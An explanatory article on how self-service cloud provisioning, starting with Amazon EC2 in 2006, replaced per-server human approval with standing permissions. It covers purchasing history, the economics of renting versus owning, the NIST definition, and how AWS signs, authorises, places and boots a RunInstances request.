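# Self-service cloud provisioning and the decline of human approval for each server

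## How did organisations get servers before 2006, and what did Amazon EC2 change?

Provisioning a computing resource, such as a server or storage space, means making it ready for a customer to use. In self-service cloud provisioning, a customer requests a rented resource over the internet and software provisions it. Until the mid-2000s, provisioning a server usually took one person to ask for it, another to agree to pay for it, and a technician to bolt it into a rack. In August 2006 Amazon opened Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which let a program start a server by sending a request over the internet, without an Amazon employee reviewing it first. Google, Microsoft and others now rent out servers in much the same way.

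A server is a computer that does work for other computers, such as sending out web pages or running long calculations. One physical server can run several virtual machines, each a software imitation of a complete computer with its own operating system, and each may belong to a different customer. The provider is the company that owns or operates the data centres and rents out their capacity. An instance is one rented server, usually a virtual machine. Customers control their instances through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Each request sent is an API call. To show the provider whose call it is, the calling program attaches proof based on its credentials, which are secret keys or temporary tokens that belong to an account. The provider uses the account to record what the customer may do and what the customer owes. Renting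 out servers, storage and networks in this way is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS.

When a manager considers a single server and signs a purchase order for it, that is per-instance approval. An account with a credit card and an upper limit is a standing permission, because someone agrees to it once and every later launch within the limit goes ahead without a new decision. EC2 let customers replace per-instance approval with standing permission. Whether they lost anything depends on what managers had been checking when they approved each server.

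### Buying a server

Few organisations publish the steps they take to buy a server, but SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, has. Its *Server & Storage Acquisition Checklist* covers the process from the first idea to the working machine and gives a rough time for most steps. The checklist is an undated draft, and a publicly funded laboratory probably has a more formal buying process than a small firm. But a company with its own machine room in the early 2000s had to complete most of the same steps in some form, so the list is a fair guide to what getting one server involved.

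A department that wanted a machine for a new project first specified the size of the computing problem, the number of users, the storage, the network speed, the budget and the date by which everything had to work. SLAC allowed between a day and a week for this. Staff then told their line managers, who had to release people for the project. Next, they designed the system, taking one to two weeks for each round of revision, while the department negotiated for floor space, racks, power, cooling and network ports. Trying out candidate machines added weeks. The department then assembled a requisition package with a detailed equipment list, warranties, support contracts and the criteria for accepting delivery. If the rules required competing bids, someone had to evaluate them and pick a supplier. SLAC estimated that the purchase alone took from one week to "many". After delivery, technicians took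 one or two weeks to mount and connect the equipment, two or three days to install the operating system, and one to four weeks to run tests, which somebody then signed off.

These times add up to about four and a half weeks if every step went as fast as possible and nobody tried out alternatives. A slow tender could turn that into months. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), a technical report from the University of California, Berkeley, also measured the time to acquire and rack new equipment in weeks. Organisations can still buy servers this way, but it has not become quicker. Customers who order from Dell, HPE or Cisco in 2026 wait between 10 and 24 weeks, according to HostingAdvice's *Server Refresh Cycles Face New Pressure as Hardware Costs and Supply Delays*.

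Each approver judged something different. Line managers judged need, meaning whether the project deserved anybody's time, and budget holders judged cost. Computing staff judged technical fit, meaning whether the room had enough power and cooling left and whether the new machine would work with existing equipment. The person who signed off the tests judged whether the supplier had delivered what it sold. Nobody inside the organisation had much reason to check who the requester was, because the requester was a colleague. Checking identity was left to the supplier, and for an ordinary commercial order that probably largely meant checking credit.

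This effort made sense because mistakes were expensive. Armbrust and colleagues give the example of a $2,100 server written off over three years. If the owner no longer needs it after one year, they have lost $1,400. An hour of a manager's time costs little compared with that loss, and even less compared with the loss on an order of fifty machines, which could reach $70,000.

Firms without a machine room could put their servers in somebody else's (colocation), but they still had to make a commitment. Jeff Barr, chief evangelist of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon subsidiary that sells computing, had run several projects that way earlier in his career. In AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2* he recalled inflexible long-term commitments and the difficulty of adding capacity on demand. He said the usual choices were to buy a server outright and depreciate it over three or five years,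 or to pay monthly under an annual commitment. The burden was heavier for young companies. Datamation reported a speech in which Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, claimed that a typical web start-up spent as much as 70 percent of its energy on back-end matters such as buying servers and negotiating contracts for internet service. Bezos was promoting Amazon's own solution to this problem, so the figure deserves some suspicion.

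### Who rented out computing before Amazon?

The main components of EC2 existed before Amazon launched it. From the 1960s onwards, time-sharing companies sold the use of large central computers to customers who dialled in from terminals and paid for what they used. By the early 2000s, hosting companies were renting out virtual machines, which they called virtual private servers, typically by the month. Armbrust and colleagues described the idea of selling computing like electricity as a "long-held dream" and asked why earlier attempts had failed.

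They argued that a successful service needed three things: capacity that appeared unlimited and came on demand, no commitment in advance, and payment for short periods of use, and that every failed attempt had lacked one or two of these. Their example was Intel Computing Services, which operated in 2000 and 2001 and required customers to negotiate a contract and commit for longer than an hour at a time. Negotiation needs a person on each side, so a service sold this way could not have dropped human approval even if its machines had started in seconds.

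Sun Microsystems, a server maker, came closer with Sun Grid, a service it announced in September 2004. The price was a dollar per processor-hour and a dollar a month per gigabyte of storage, according to The Economist's *Who wants to buy a computon?* (2005). The public could not use the service for another year, and in the meantime Sun sold the same capacity to large firms in the old way. These firms committed to volume contracts, according to Datamation's *Sun ready to light public grid*. They could also reserve a number of processors for a certain period and raise a purchase order, as a Sun director explained in InternetNews' *Grid Computing For Sale, PayPal Accepted*.

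Part of the delay came from the US government. "Our servers are considered munitions by the federal government," Sun's president, Jonathan Schwartz, told McMillan in *Security to blame for Sun Grid stumble*. Officials wanted to know who all the users were, so Sun barred customers in certain countries and made each new user wait 24 hours after signing up so it could check for export control violations. It is unclear whether an employee or a program did the checking.

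Sun Grid opened to the public in the United States on 22 March 2006, five months before EC2. Schwartz contrasted it with earlier "on demand" services, which he said involved custom financing contracts and "a sales rep in a crisp blue suit ready to negotiate". Burt (2006) reported in *Sun Grid Open for Business* that anyone with a browser and a credit card or PayPal account could buy time, after a day for processing. So a stranger could already rent a large amount of computing from a big company without talking to anybody. Sun still checked each customer's identity, but only once, at registration, and not for each job.

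Unlike the service Amazon was about to sell, Sun Grid did not give customers a server of their own to set up as they liked. Customers put their applications on Sun's machines, ran them, paid and removed them, and Sun then cleared that part of the grid for the next user (Burt, 2006, *Sun to Open Public Portion of Grid*). Sun Grid also did not yet have the APIs that would let a customer's software send work to it automatically, so someone had to do this by hand in a browser.

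Human reviewers still decide who gets time on the largest publicly funded supercomputers. That time is scarce and users mostly do not pay for it, so committees read proposals and choose between applicants on scientific merit. Fortune (2015), in an article on medical researchers who had turned to the cloud, described the older procedure as signing up for time at a national supercomputing centre and then waiting "for weeks if not months". Smaller university systems can also require approval. Under Wichita State University's *Export Compliance Computing* procedure, a department chair and the export control officer must both approve a user before that person can access servers for export-controlled work. Their approval is a standing permission, so the user does not need new approval for each job.

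### The EC2 beta

Barr announced EC2 in August 2006 in the AWS blog post *Amazon EC2 Beta*. Customers paid 10 cents per clock hour, charged to their AWS account, for a virtual machine about as fast as a 1.7 GHz Xeon processor, with 1.75 GB of memory and 160 GB of disk. To start one, a customer stored a machine image, a packaged operating system ready to boot, and then made API calls to assign the image to a virtual machine. Places in the beta were limited, with more to follow, and each account could run up to 20 virtual servers, "or more by special arrangement".

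Earlier in the same post, Barr had promised readers as many virtual processors as they needed, which could be true only for customers who needed no more than twenty or who asked for more. He gave no reason for the limit. Twenty servers running for a 30-day month cost $1,440, so the limit capped what an ordinary account could owe Amazon for computing. It also protected a stock of hardware that was presumably small at the start. Either would have been a sensible reason for it. A customer who wanted a twenty-first server again had to make a request that Amazon could refuse.

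Below that line, cost was no longer much of a reason to require the old approvals. Daniel Drucker, one of the prospective users Barr quoted, wanted to analyse brain scans on 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. At 10 cents per machine per hour, he could rent 20 machines on EC2 for two hours for $4, without involving a manager. Under the purchasing procedure at a place like SLAC, his group would have had to justify buying a cluster that would sit idle most of the time, and a sensible manager would have refused.

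Amazon (2007) announced in a press release on 16 October 2007 that the EC2 beta, which had restricted new registrations, was open to all developers. The notice on the subsidiary's own website, AWS's *Amazon EC2* (2007), is dated 22 October, but readers were already discussing the news on the 16th in Slashdot's *Amazon EC2 open to all* (2007), so the earlier date is right. Amazon claimed that more than 265,000 developers had signed up to use AWS by then. These developers had accounts before they ever asked for a server, so they had already passed the step at which a provider might have checked who they were.

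With the opening, Amazon also offered larger machines, up to eight times as powerful as the original and priced at up to 80 cents an hour. Datamation reported that developers could use web service interfaces to "requisition" virtual machines. At SLAC, a "requisition" was a package of documents that went to a purchasing office.

EC2 left beta on 23 October 2008, the date on AWS's *Amazon EC2 Exits Beta and Now Offers a Service Level Agreement* (2008). Amazon now promised 99.95 percent availability and offered customers credits if the service fell short. The limit on instances had not changed. In AWS's *Big Day for Amazon EC2*, Barr wrote that regular accounts could run up to 20 instances at the same time, and that Amazon granted requests for hundreds and even thousands more "all the time". Ordinary customers who wanted more than 20 no longer needed a special arrangement, but they still had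 to fill in a form. Providers today call such a limit a quota, and the modern versions are more elaborate.

Amazon offered no web page for starting a server until 8 January 2009, about two years and four months after EC2 launched, when it announced the first test version of its management console (AWS, 2009). Kinlane (2011), in *History of APIs*, put the gap at three years, which is slightly too long. Customers could now control their servers, in Amazon's words, "without programming directly to an API". In CloudPundit's *Touring Amazon’s management console* (2009), a reviewer who tried the console two days later described a large "Launch instances" button and a window for choosing a machine image. The reviewer found the console reasonably friendly but did not think it would let a novice run a data centre.

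Amazon built EC2 for programs first and added a console for people later. Automating server launches therefore didn't require removing a human step, because the service had never had one. The programmer Willison (2009) welcomed the console, noting that people had been managing their servers from a Firefox extension. He also complained that a customer still had to manage all its servers through a single shared Amazon account. If a whole company shares one account, the provider cannot distinguish an engineer who has permission to start a server from a colleague who does not.

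### The economic case

Armbrust and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of why a company would give up a procedure that had protected it from wasting money, in the month after the console appeared. They had used AWS since January 2008, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that funded their laboratory. These ties are a reason for caution, although readers can check the argument from the numbers they printed.

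Demand for most services varies, and the peak is often 2 to 10 times the average. An organisation that owns its servers has to buy enough for the peak, so some sit idle the rest of the time. Armbrust and colleagues cited estimates that servers in data centres used between 5 and 20 percent of their capacity. Suppose a service needs 500 servers at noon and 100 at midnight, with an average of 300. It uses 300 × 24 = 7,200 server-hours a day, but its owner has to pay for 500 × 24 = 12,000, which is 1.7 times as many. Renting by the hour is therefore cheaper as long as a rented server-hour costs less than 1.7 times an owned one.

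They put the general case as an inequality. Renting is the better choice when

UserHours(cloud) × (revenue − Cost(cloud)) ≥ UserHours(data centre) × (revenue − Cost(data centre) / Utilisation)

Both sides are profits. Revenue and cost are per hour of one user's time, and utilisation is the share of the owned capacity that does useful work. If both options serve the same number of user-hours, the user-hours and revenue cancel, and renting is at least as profitable as owning when the cloud price is no higher than the cost of owning divided by utilisation. In the example, utilisation is 300/500, or 0.6, and 1/0.6 is about 1.7, as before. Owners cannot avoid this extra cost by running their machines at full capacity, because response times grow without limit as utilisation approaches 1. Armbrust and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 0.6 to 0.8.

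The number of user-hours can differ between the two sides because underestimating demand can drive users away. In one hypothetical case, a website's owner saves on hardware by buying only enough servers for 400,000 users, but the site draws 500,000 in its first hour after good press. If one in ten of the badly served visitors never comes back, the site loses 10,000 users at once and keeps losing more while the rush lasts.

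Whether renting is cheaper then depends on how much more a rented hour costs than an owned one, and the report is less reliable on this point than its reputation suggests. Armbrust and colleagues calculated that a dollar spent on hardware in 2008 bought 128 hours of processor time, and that the same amount cost $2.56 on EC2. They then doubled the cost of owning to $2, to allow for power, cooling and the building. Renting would therefore cost 1.28 times as much as owning and pay off for anyone whose utilisation is below 78 percent, which would cover nearly everybody. But the calculation printed next to the $2.56 multiplies 128 hours by two virtual machines at 10 cents each, which comes to $25.60, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. If the price was really $25.60, renting would pay off only at a utilisation below about 8 percent, and many of the owners in the estimates they surveyed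 would have done better to keep their machines.

In 2009, the saving from renting was uncertain for a load that was steady or that rose and fell predictably each day. The case for renting is much stronger for work that comes in bursts, because renting 1,000 servers for an hour costs the same as renting one for 1,000 hours, whereas buying 1,000 servers costs far more than buying one. Peter Harkins, an engineer at The Washington Post, used 200 instances to convert 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel documents into a web-friendly format within nine hours of their release. No purchasing department could have supplied 200 servers that day. The job took 1,407 server-hours, or about $141 at the basic rate.

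The most famous example of getting servers without anyone's permission is Animoto, a start-up that turned customers' photographs into videos. When it launched on Facebook, demand doubled roughly every 12 hours, and Armbrust and colleagues report that it grew from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days. Barr reports a slower rise, from fewer than 100 instances to 3,400 in a week. In either case, planning in advance would not have helped. But 3,400 servers was 170 times the limit for a regular account, so unless Animoto spread its servers over many accounts, Amazon must have agreed to raise its limit. Animoto therefore very likely did need permission, though only once and for a large number of servers.

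Quick provisioning did not help with some jobs. Armbrust and colleagues described a biology laboratory that produces 500 GB of data in each experiment and needs 50 hours to process it on its own machines. A thousand EC2 instances would process it in one hour, for $100 plus $50 in transfer fees, but sending the data over the laboratory's internet connection would take 55 hours. Posting the disks instead would reduce the total time to about 20 hours.

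Someone who rents a server by the hour can correct a mistake by switching it off, which removes the $1,400 penalty for an unwanted machine. The risk of having too many or too few servers passes to the provider, which spreads it over many customers and charges for doing so. A manager's approval of each server then costs more than the error it might prevent. This economic argument covers only cost. A cheap server can do just as much harm if it is used to break the law or attack somebody else's network. The argument also assumes that a person or program switches off unwanted servers, since a customer who forgets to do so keeps paying.

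The Berkeley group also observed that Amazon's customers needed only a credit card, which had replaced the supplier's judgement of its customer. They compared AWS with PayPal. A small trader who wanted to accept credit cards had once needed a contract with a payment processor, as part of a wider business relationship, but PayPal let any individual accept them without a contract. The group called this a shift from "high-touch, high-margin, high-commitment" service to low-touch, low-margin, low-commitment service. A card is reasonable evidence that somebody will pay, but weaker evidence of who will use the server and for what.

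### The NIST definition

By 2011, provisioning without human involvement had become part of the definition of cloud computing. That September, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, published a definition that governments and companies still use. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five essential characteristics. One is on-demand self-service, which lets customers provision computing capabilities themselves, automatically and "without requiring human interaction with each service provider". The other four are access over a network, pooling of the provider's resources among many customers, rapid growth and shrinkage of capacity, and metering of use. EC2 closely fits the paper's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers can provision processing, storage, networks and other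 fundamental resources and run whatever software they choose on them, including operating systems.

"Essential" here only helps define the term "cloud computing". Mell and Grance wrote the definition for US federal agencies, left others free to use it, and did not intend it to prescribe any particular way of running a service. A company that has a salesperson approve every server breaks no rule, though it does not sell cloud computing in NIST's sense.

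The wording also covers less than it may seem to. It concerns provisioning, so a provider that spent a day checking each new customer, as Sun did, and then let the customer start servers alone would still qualify. It is less clear how limits on the number of servers fit the definition. Mell and Grance wrote that capabilities "often appear to be unlimited" to the customer, but an EC2 customer who had reached 20 instances could not provision another one unilaterally. The human interaction they excluded is interaction with the provider, and they wrote nothing about whether an employee needs a manager's consent before using the company's account. In a private cloud, which one organisation has to itself and may run itself, the provider can be the company's own IT department. Read literally, the definition then excludes interaction with IT staff to launch a server, but still allows the company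 to require a manager's consent.

The drug maker Eli Lilly was an early enthusiast for EC2. Miller (2009), in *Pharmaceuticals Test-Drive the Cloud*, repeats an employee's boast of starting a cluster of 64 machines, analysing biological sequences and shutting the cluster down in 20 minutes. Sixty-four machines was more than three times the ordinary limit at the time, so Lilly had presumably obtained a higher limit beforehand. According to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly lets researchers expense cloud time*, the IT group prepared templates from which scientists could commission their own servers, at prices from 8.5 cents an hour, and the scientists paid with corporate credit cards. The IT group still judged technical fit, but only once, when it wrote the template. Whoever checked the card statements reviewed the cost after the servers had run.

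## What happens between an API request and a running server?

When no employee reads an order for a server, software has to determine which account the order comes from, whether the customer's rules permit it, and which physical machine has room. On EC2, this process begins when a program calls RunInstances. The program may be an engineer's script, Amazon's web console, or auto scaling software, which adds and removes servers according to measured load.

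### The RunInstances request

A request for up to three small servers can be as short as this:

```
Action=RunInstances
ImageId=ami-31814f58
InstanceType=t2.micro
MinCount=1
MaxCount=3
```

ImageId identifies the machine image the servers will boot. InstanceType sets their size, and t2.micro is one of the smallest. MinCount is the fewest servers the customer will accept, and MaxCount is the most it wants. AWS's reference page for the call, *RunInstances*, lists dozens of other parameters, nearly all optional. For example, if the customer doesn't choose a network for the servers to join, AWS uses the account's default network.

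Most of the cost depends on the instance type. By August 2026, EC2 offered more than 1,200 types in 39 regions, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026). If the customer replaces "t2.micro" with "p5.48xlarge", the same five lines request machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors each, which companies use to train large AI models. The RunInstances call stays the same length, whereas a purchasing office usually requires more paperwork as the price rises.

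The request also has no field for stating why the server is needed. The closest thing is a tag, a label such as "cost-center: cc123" that the customer can attach to a server. An administrator can write a rule that blocks any launch without certain tags, and AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* includes one that requires "purpose=webserver". A program can be written to supply the required tag whether or not it is true.

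Two of the optional parameters replace small jobs that people used to do. UserData holds a script that runs when the server first boots, so the server can start work before anyone logs in. ClientToken guards against duplicate orders. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the request may or may not have gone through, and sending it again might start a second set of servers. AWS treats two requests with the same token as one.

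### How the provider recognises the caller

Anyone on the internet could send those five lines, so the program also has to sign them. The customer has an access key ID, which works like a user name and appears in each request, and a secret access key. AWS's signing method, Signature Version 4, lets the program show that it has the secret key without sending it.

The program first rewrites the request in a standard layout called the canonical request. AWS specifies the order: the HTTP method, the path, the parameters sorted alphabetically, certain headers, a list of those headers, and a hash of the request's body. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, and changing a single character gives a completely different string. The layout has to be strict because AWS will later hash its own copy of the request, and one extra space would make the two hashes differ.

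Next, the program hashes the canonical request and combines the result with the time, the date, the region and the name of the service. This is the "string to sign". To sign it, the program uses HMAC-SHA256, a hash function that takes a key as well as a text, so that only someone with the key can compute the result. It does not use the secret access key directly but derives a narrower key from it in four steps:

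```
DateKey    = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, "20260107")
RegionKey  = HMAC(DateKey, "us-east-1")
ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, "ec2")
SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")

Signature  = HMAC(SigningKey, string to sign)
```

Each result becomes the key for the next line. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation, so someone who steals the signing key can use it for only one service, in one region, on one day. Stealing the secret access key would let them derive every signing key until the customer cancels that secret access key.

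When the request arrives, AWS repeats the calculation with the secret that belongs to the access key ID and rejects the request if the two signatures differ. If somebody intercepts the request and changes MaxCount from 3 to 300, the hash of the canonical request changes and the signature no longer matches. AWS also refuses most requests that arrive more than five minutes after their time stamp, which limits what anyone can do with a recorded copy. A variant called SigV4a uses a private key and a public key, so that one signature can be valid in several regions and AWS has to store only the public key.

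AWS lists "Verify the identity of the requester" among the purposes of signing, but a valid signature proves only that the requester had the secret access key, or a key derived from it, and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the request since. An engineer at a keyboard, a scheduled job, an AI agent working in the engineer's terminal and a thief with a copy of the key would all produce the same signature for the same request at the same second, so the signature doesn't show which of them sent it. The signature also doesn't show what the servers are for.

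Few programmers write the signing code themselves, because Amazon's command-line tool and programming libraries sign requests automatically with the keys the user gave them. As a result, any program that can run the tool under the user's login can sign requests as that user.

### How AWS decides whether to allow the launch

After authenticating the caller, AWS collects the details of the request and works out which of the customer's policies apply to it, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. A policy is a document in which an administrator marks actions as "Allow" or "Deny", with optional conditions. Administrators usually attach policies to users and roles. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily, and it has no permanent key of its own.

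AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. A new user in a company's account therefore can't launch anything until an administrator writes a policy that permits it. But the root user, the login that comes with each account, has full access by default. An explicit "Deny" in any applicable policy overrides every "Allow".

A company with many accounts can group them into an organisation and use service control policies to set limits for all of them. AWS's *SCP syntax* explains that these policies restrict permissions but don't grant any. If the organisation's policy permits only the storage service, even a user with full administrator rights in one of its accounts can't start a server.

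The fullest description of the order of checks is in documentation that AWS (2025) published in draft for its European Sovereign Cloud, and the shorter account on AWS's main site agrees with it. Leaving aside the root user, and policies that customers attach to resources and not to callers, AWS allows a request only if

no policy denies it, and
the organisation's limits allow it, and
the caller's own policies allow it, and
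the caller's permissions boundary, if there is one, allows it, and
the session policy, if there is one, allows it.

A permissions boundary limits what one user or role can do, whatever its other policies allow. A session policy similarly limits one period of temporary access.

Analysts at a hypothetical company share a role with a sample AWS policy that allows them to launch t2.micro or t2.small instances. The policy must also allow the use of images, disks, networks and several other resources, because a launch involves all of them and AWS permits a request only if every part of it is allowed. The company has also adopted an organisation-wide rule from AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* that denies the launch of any instance type except t2.micro. Otherwise, its organisation-wide policies allow everything, and it has set no permissions boundaries or session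 policies.

An analyst sends a request for up to three t2.micro servers. The organisation's "Deny" applies only to other server types, so it has no effect here. The organisation's general policy and the role's own policy both allow the launch, so AWS lets the request through.

The analyst then changes the type to t2.small. The role's policy still allows this, but the organisation's "Deny" now applies, and AWS refuses the request. Giving the role another "Allow" would not help; someone who controls the organisation's policies would have to change the rule. The analyst's program gets back an error, which it can handle like any other, for instance by asking for a t2.micro. It could also have tested its permissions beforehand with the DryRun parameter, which makes AWS run the permission check without launching anything.

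Neither policy contains a number. Anyone who can start one t2.micro under these rules can start as many as the account's quota allows.

Policies can test a server's size, region, image and tags, which covers much of what budget holders and computing staff used to check before a purchase. Line managers also used to ask whether the project needed a server at all, which software can't judge from the contents of the request.

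### Quota, capacity and placement

AWS then checks that the request's MinCount and MaxCount are between 1 and the account's quota for that instance type in that region. It also limits how quickly an account can send launch requests.

AWS recommends that a customer who wants 500 instances send five requests for 100 each, which is faster than sending one large request. Splitting the request does not get around the EC2 quota, because the quota applies to everything the account is running, not to the size of one request. In a purchasing office, by contrast, splitting a large order is a well-known way to get around a spending limit, and auditors look for it.

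AWS then looks for free machines in one Availability Zone, a group of data centres within the region. If there is room for only two of the three servers, a customer who set MinCount to 1 gets two, while one who set it to 3 gets none and has to try again later or elsewhere. Because the request includes both counts, the customer doesn't have to discuss a partial order with a salesperson.

*Making EC2 boot time 8x faster*, by Depot, a company that runs software builds on EC2, lists what AWS does after it receives the request. AWS creates a disk from the machine image, gives the instance a private network address, chooses a physical host and boots the machine. The customer can influence the choice of host, for example by requesting hardware not shared with other customers. If the customer has reserved capacity, the instance uses a matching reservation by default.

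The reply to the call contains an identifier for each new instance and normally gives its state as "pending". The program can then check the state every few seconds until it changes to "running".

According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, an instance costs nothing while it is pending. Once it is running, AWS charges for every second, with a minimum of one minute, even if nobody connects to it. A job that takes 20 seconds therefore costs as much as one that takes 60. In 2006, when Amazon charged by the clock hour, the 20-second job would have cost as much as an hour's work. AWS charges separately for disks, and keeps charging for them after the customer stops the server. Nobody has to approve the charges as they accumulate, although customers can set up alerts.

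### How long does it take?

Published start-up times for EC2 range from under three seconds to several minutes, partly because people start and stop the clock at different points.

In *EC2 boot time benchmarking* (2021), the programmer Colin Percival describes a tool he wrote to time each stage of the process. It measures how long the call takes to return, how long the instance then takes to go from "pending" to "running", and how long the new server takes to first respond to a connection attempt and then to accept one. In his results, as quoted by readers on Hacker News (2021), the call took about 1.5 seconds and the change to "running" another 6.9, whichever machine image he tried. The server then took between 1.23 and about 70 seconds to become available, depending on the image. Amazon's part of the work was therefore quick and consistent, and most of the variation came from the operating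 system the customer chose. AWS describes a running instance as ready to use, but servers with the slowest images took more than a minute longer to become available.

These times also make it very unlikely that an Amazon employee approves each launch, because nobody could read, consider and answer every request within 1.5 seconds at any hour.

Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of VM Startup Times in Public IaaS Clouds*, took more measurements and compared two providers. Over three months in 2020 their software created servers on AWS and Google Cloud every hour on the hour, in trials of at least 14 consecutive days, and collected more than 300,000 data points from each provider. They timed each launch from the API call to the first successful login, because they considered the providers' own status reports unreliable. They also restarted servers that they had stopped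 a few minutes earlier. The averages were:

| Operating system and type of start | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, new server | 55.9 s | 124.1 s |
| Windows, new server | 89.7 s | 107.5 s |
| Linux, restarted server | 34.0 s | 32.8 s |
| Windows, restarted server | 24.5 s | 22.2 s |

Restarting was quicker and took about the same time on both services, since the image was already on the machine. Image size hardly mattered on AWS, but on Google larger images took longer unless the customer had used the same image in about the last 75 minutes. Hao and colleagues filled their images with 32 to 256 GB of data, so an ordinary Google customer with a smaller image probably waited less than 124 seconds. These figures are from 2020, and both services may have become faster since.

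Later studies of AWS give similar or slightly shorter times. *Boxer* (2024), a paper on making applications scale faster, reports an experiment, repeated 32 times, in which EC2 took tens of seconds to allocate a server, initialise it and return a first byte of data. That excludes the time the customer's application needs to start. *Reconciling Strict SLOs with Low Cost under Fine-Grained Load Fluctuations* (2026) says a new virtual machine often takes a minute or more to start, but bases this on earlier work, not a new measurement.

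With effort, customers can make servers boot much faster. Depot reported cutting its boot time on EC2 from 40 seconds to 5, and its engineer Batista (2025), in *Accelerating builds*, cut a tuned system's boot time from 4 seconds to 2.8. Depot sells fast builds, so it has an interest in reporting impressive numbers, but the results are plausible compared with Percival's fastest images.

An average start-up time doesn't show how long the slowest launches take. In *Shaved Ice* (2025), Snowflake, which rents out data-analysis software that runs on other companies' clouds, reported that its 90th- and 99th-percentile start-up times on three major clouds were in the range of minutes. AWS's FAQ gives the cautious estimate that all the servers in a request typically begin to boot in less than 10 minutes.

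A launch typically takes between a few seconds and two minutes, though some take several minutes. Even the quickest purchase at SLAC took weeks. If a manager now spent five minutes on each request, a one-minute launch would take six minutes, even if the manager were always available. Many engineers already find a minute too slow. To avoid this wait, Snowflake keeps a pool of servers running so that customers who want more computing power get it at once. Because software starts these servers before customers ask for them, a reviewer would have only a forecast to approve.

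### Servers that start other servers

Leaving a permanent secret key on a server is risky because anyone who copies it can use it until somebody notices. AWS offers temporary credentials instead. A person or program allowed to assume a role receives a new access key ID, secret key and session token, which all expire together, usually within hours. The program signs its requests with the new keys as usual and must include the session token.

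A server can also have a role, which the customer specifies in another RunInstances parameter, IamInstanceProfile. Programs on the server can then get temporary credentials from a metadata service accessible from inside the instance. They can get new credentials before the old ones expire, so nobody has to type in a password or renew the credentials by hand.

If the role's policies allow RunInstances, the server can start other servers. A company that processes video, for example, might keep one small server running to watch a queue of jobs. When the queue grows, a program on that server signs a RunInstances request with its temporary credentials and starts ten more machines, which shut themselves down once the queue is empty. An administrator authorized these launches when they wrote the role's policy, perhaps years earlier, and AWS checks each launch against that policy as it would a request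 from an engineer's laptop. AWS's documentation for its automation service includes a ready-made step of this kind, which launches a server with a role attached, tries up to three times and aborts if those attempts fail.

The new servers can have the same role as the one that started them, which lets them start servers too. If every server started one more each minute, a single server would become 1,024 in ten minutes, unless the account first reached its quota or request rate limit. A company would be unlikely to set this up on purpose, but a programming error could cause it.

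AWS requires callers to have a separate permission, called PassRole, before they can attach a role to a server. This reduces the risk that someone who can do little more than launch servers will launch one with an administrator's role and use that role's permissions. Temporary credentials also do less damage than permanent ones if they leak, but a request signed with them proves only that the sender had the credentials. The request can be traced to a role and a session, but if several programs on the server use the same role, the signature doesn't show which one sent it.

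### Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure handle a launch request in much the same way as AWS, differing mainly in how the caller proves it is authorized. On both, a program normally exchanges its credentials for an access token, which typically lasts about an hour, and sends the token with every call. Until the token expires, anyone who obtains it can make any request its owner could, whereas an intercepted AWS signature works only for the request it was computed for.

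Permissions also work somewhat differently on Google Cloud and Azure than on AWS. Google arranges its customers' resources in a tree of organisations, folders and projects, and permission granted higher up passes down, so someone allowed to launch servers in a folder can do so in every project inside it. Azure has a similar tree. An AWS service control policy passes down only limits, not permissions. Companies on Azure can set limits with a separate service, Azure Policy, which can refuse particular sizes of machine, for instance. Servers on both Google Cloud and Azure can have their own identities, which Google calls service accounts and Microsoft calls managed identities, and these let them start more servers if they have the right permissions.

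### Which steps involve a person?

No Amazon employee takes part in an ordinary EC2 launch. A person on the customer's side may send the request, but when auto scaling or another server sends it, no one on that side is involved either. People can affect the outcome through earlier decisions.

| Step | Who or what does it | Does a person take part in this launch? | Earlier human decisions that affect it |
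|---|---|---|---|
| Write and send the request | Customer's program or the console | Only if someone types the command or clicks the button | Someone wrote or set up the program |
| Sign the request | Customer's software | No | Someone created the key or role |
| Recompute the signature | Provider's software | No | None for this customer |
| Evaluate permissions | Provider's software | No | Administrators wrote the policies |
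| Check the quota | Provider's software | No | Someone may have asked for a higher limit |
| Find capacity and choose a host | Provider's software | No | The provider decided how many machines to install |
| Boot the server | Provider's software, then the customer's operating system | No | Someone built the machine image |
| Start charging | Provider's software | No | Someone opened the account and gave a means of payment |

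## What became of approval inside the customer's own organisation?

Amazon removed its own staff from the launch process, but a customer can still require a manager's signature before anyone sends a RunInstances request. AWS has no way of knowing whether the manager signed. Companies that stopped approving each server made that choice themselves, and they usually approved something else instead, such as a type of request, a configuration file or the maximum number of servers a program may start.

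### Change advisory boards and standard changes

A purchase order was often only the first approval. Once the hardware had arrived, an engineer in a large organisation might also need permission to connect it to live systems, because a badly configured server can disrupt others. Many organisations took this procedure from ITIL, a collection of guidance on running IT services that the British government began in the 1980s. The ITIL glossary (2011) defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect IT services, which includes adding a new server.

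Under ITIL, a change advisory board helps assess, authorise and schedule changes. Its members usually come from the IT department, the rest of the business and outside suppliers. Unlike a budget holder, who wants to know whether a server is worth the money, the board mostly wants to know whether it will break something.

Boards do not have to consider every change. A "standard change" is a low-risk, fairly common change that is authorised in advance and must follow a set procedure. ITIL's examples are resetting a password and providing standard equipment to a new employee. Staff log these changes but do not file a request for each one. The organisation examines the procedure once, so a standard change is a standing permission, much like an AWS role that allows its holder to launch servers.

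Continuous Delivery (2010), a website that promotes frequent, automated software releases, listed standard changes among the ways to speed up ITIL approval. Board members could also approve changes electronically without meeting, and the organisation could decide in advance which members had to approve each type of change.

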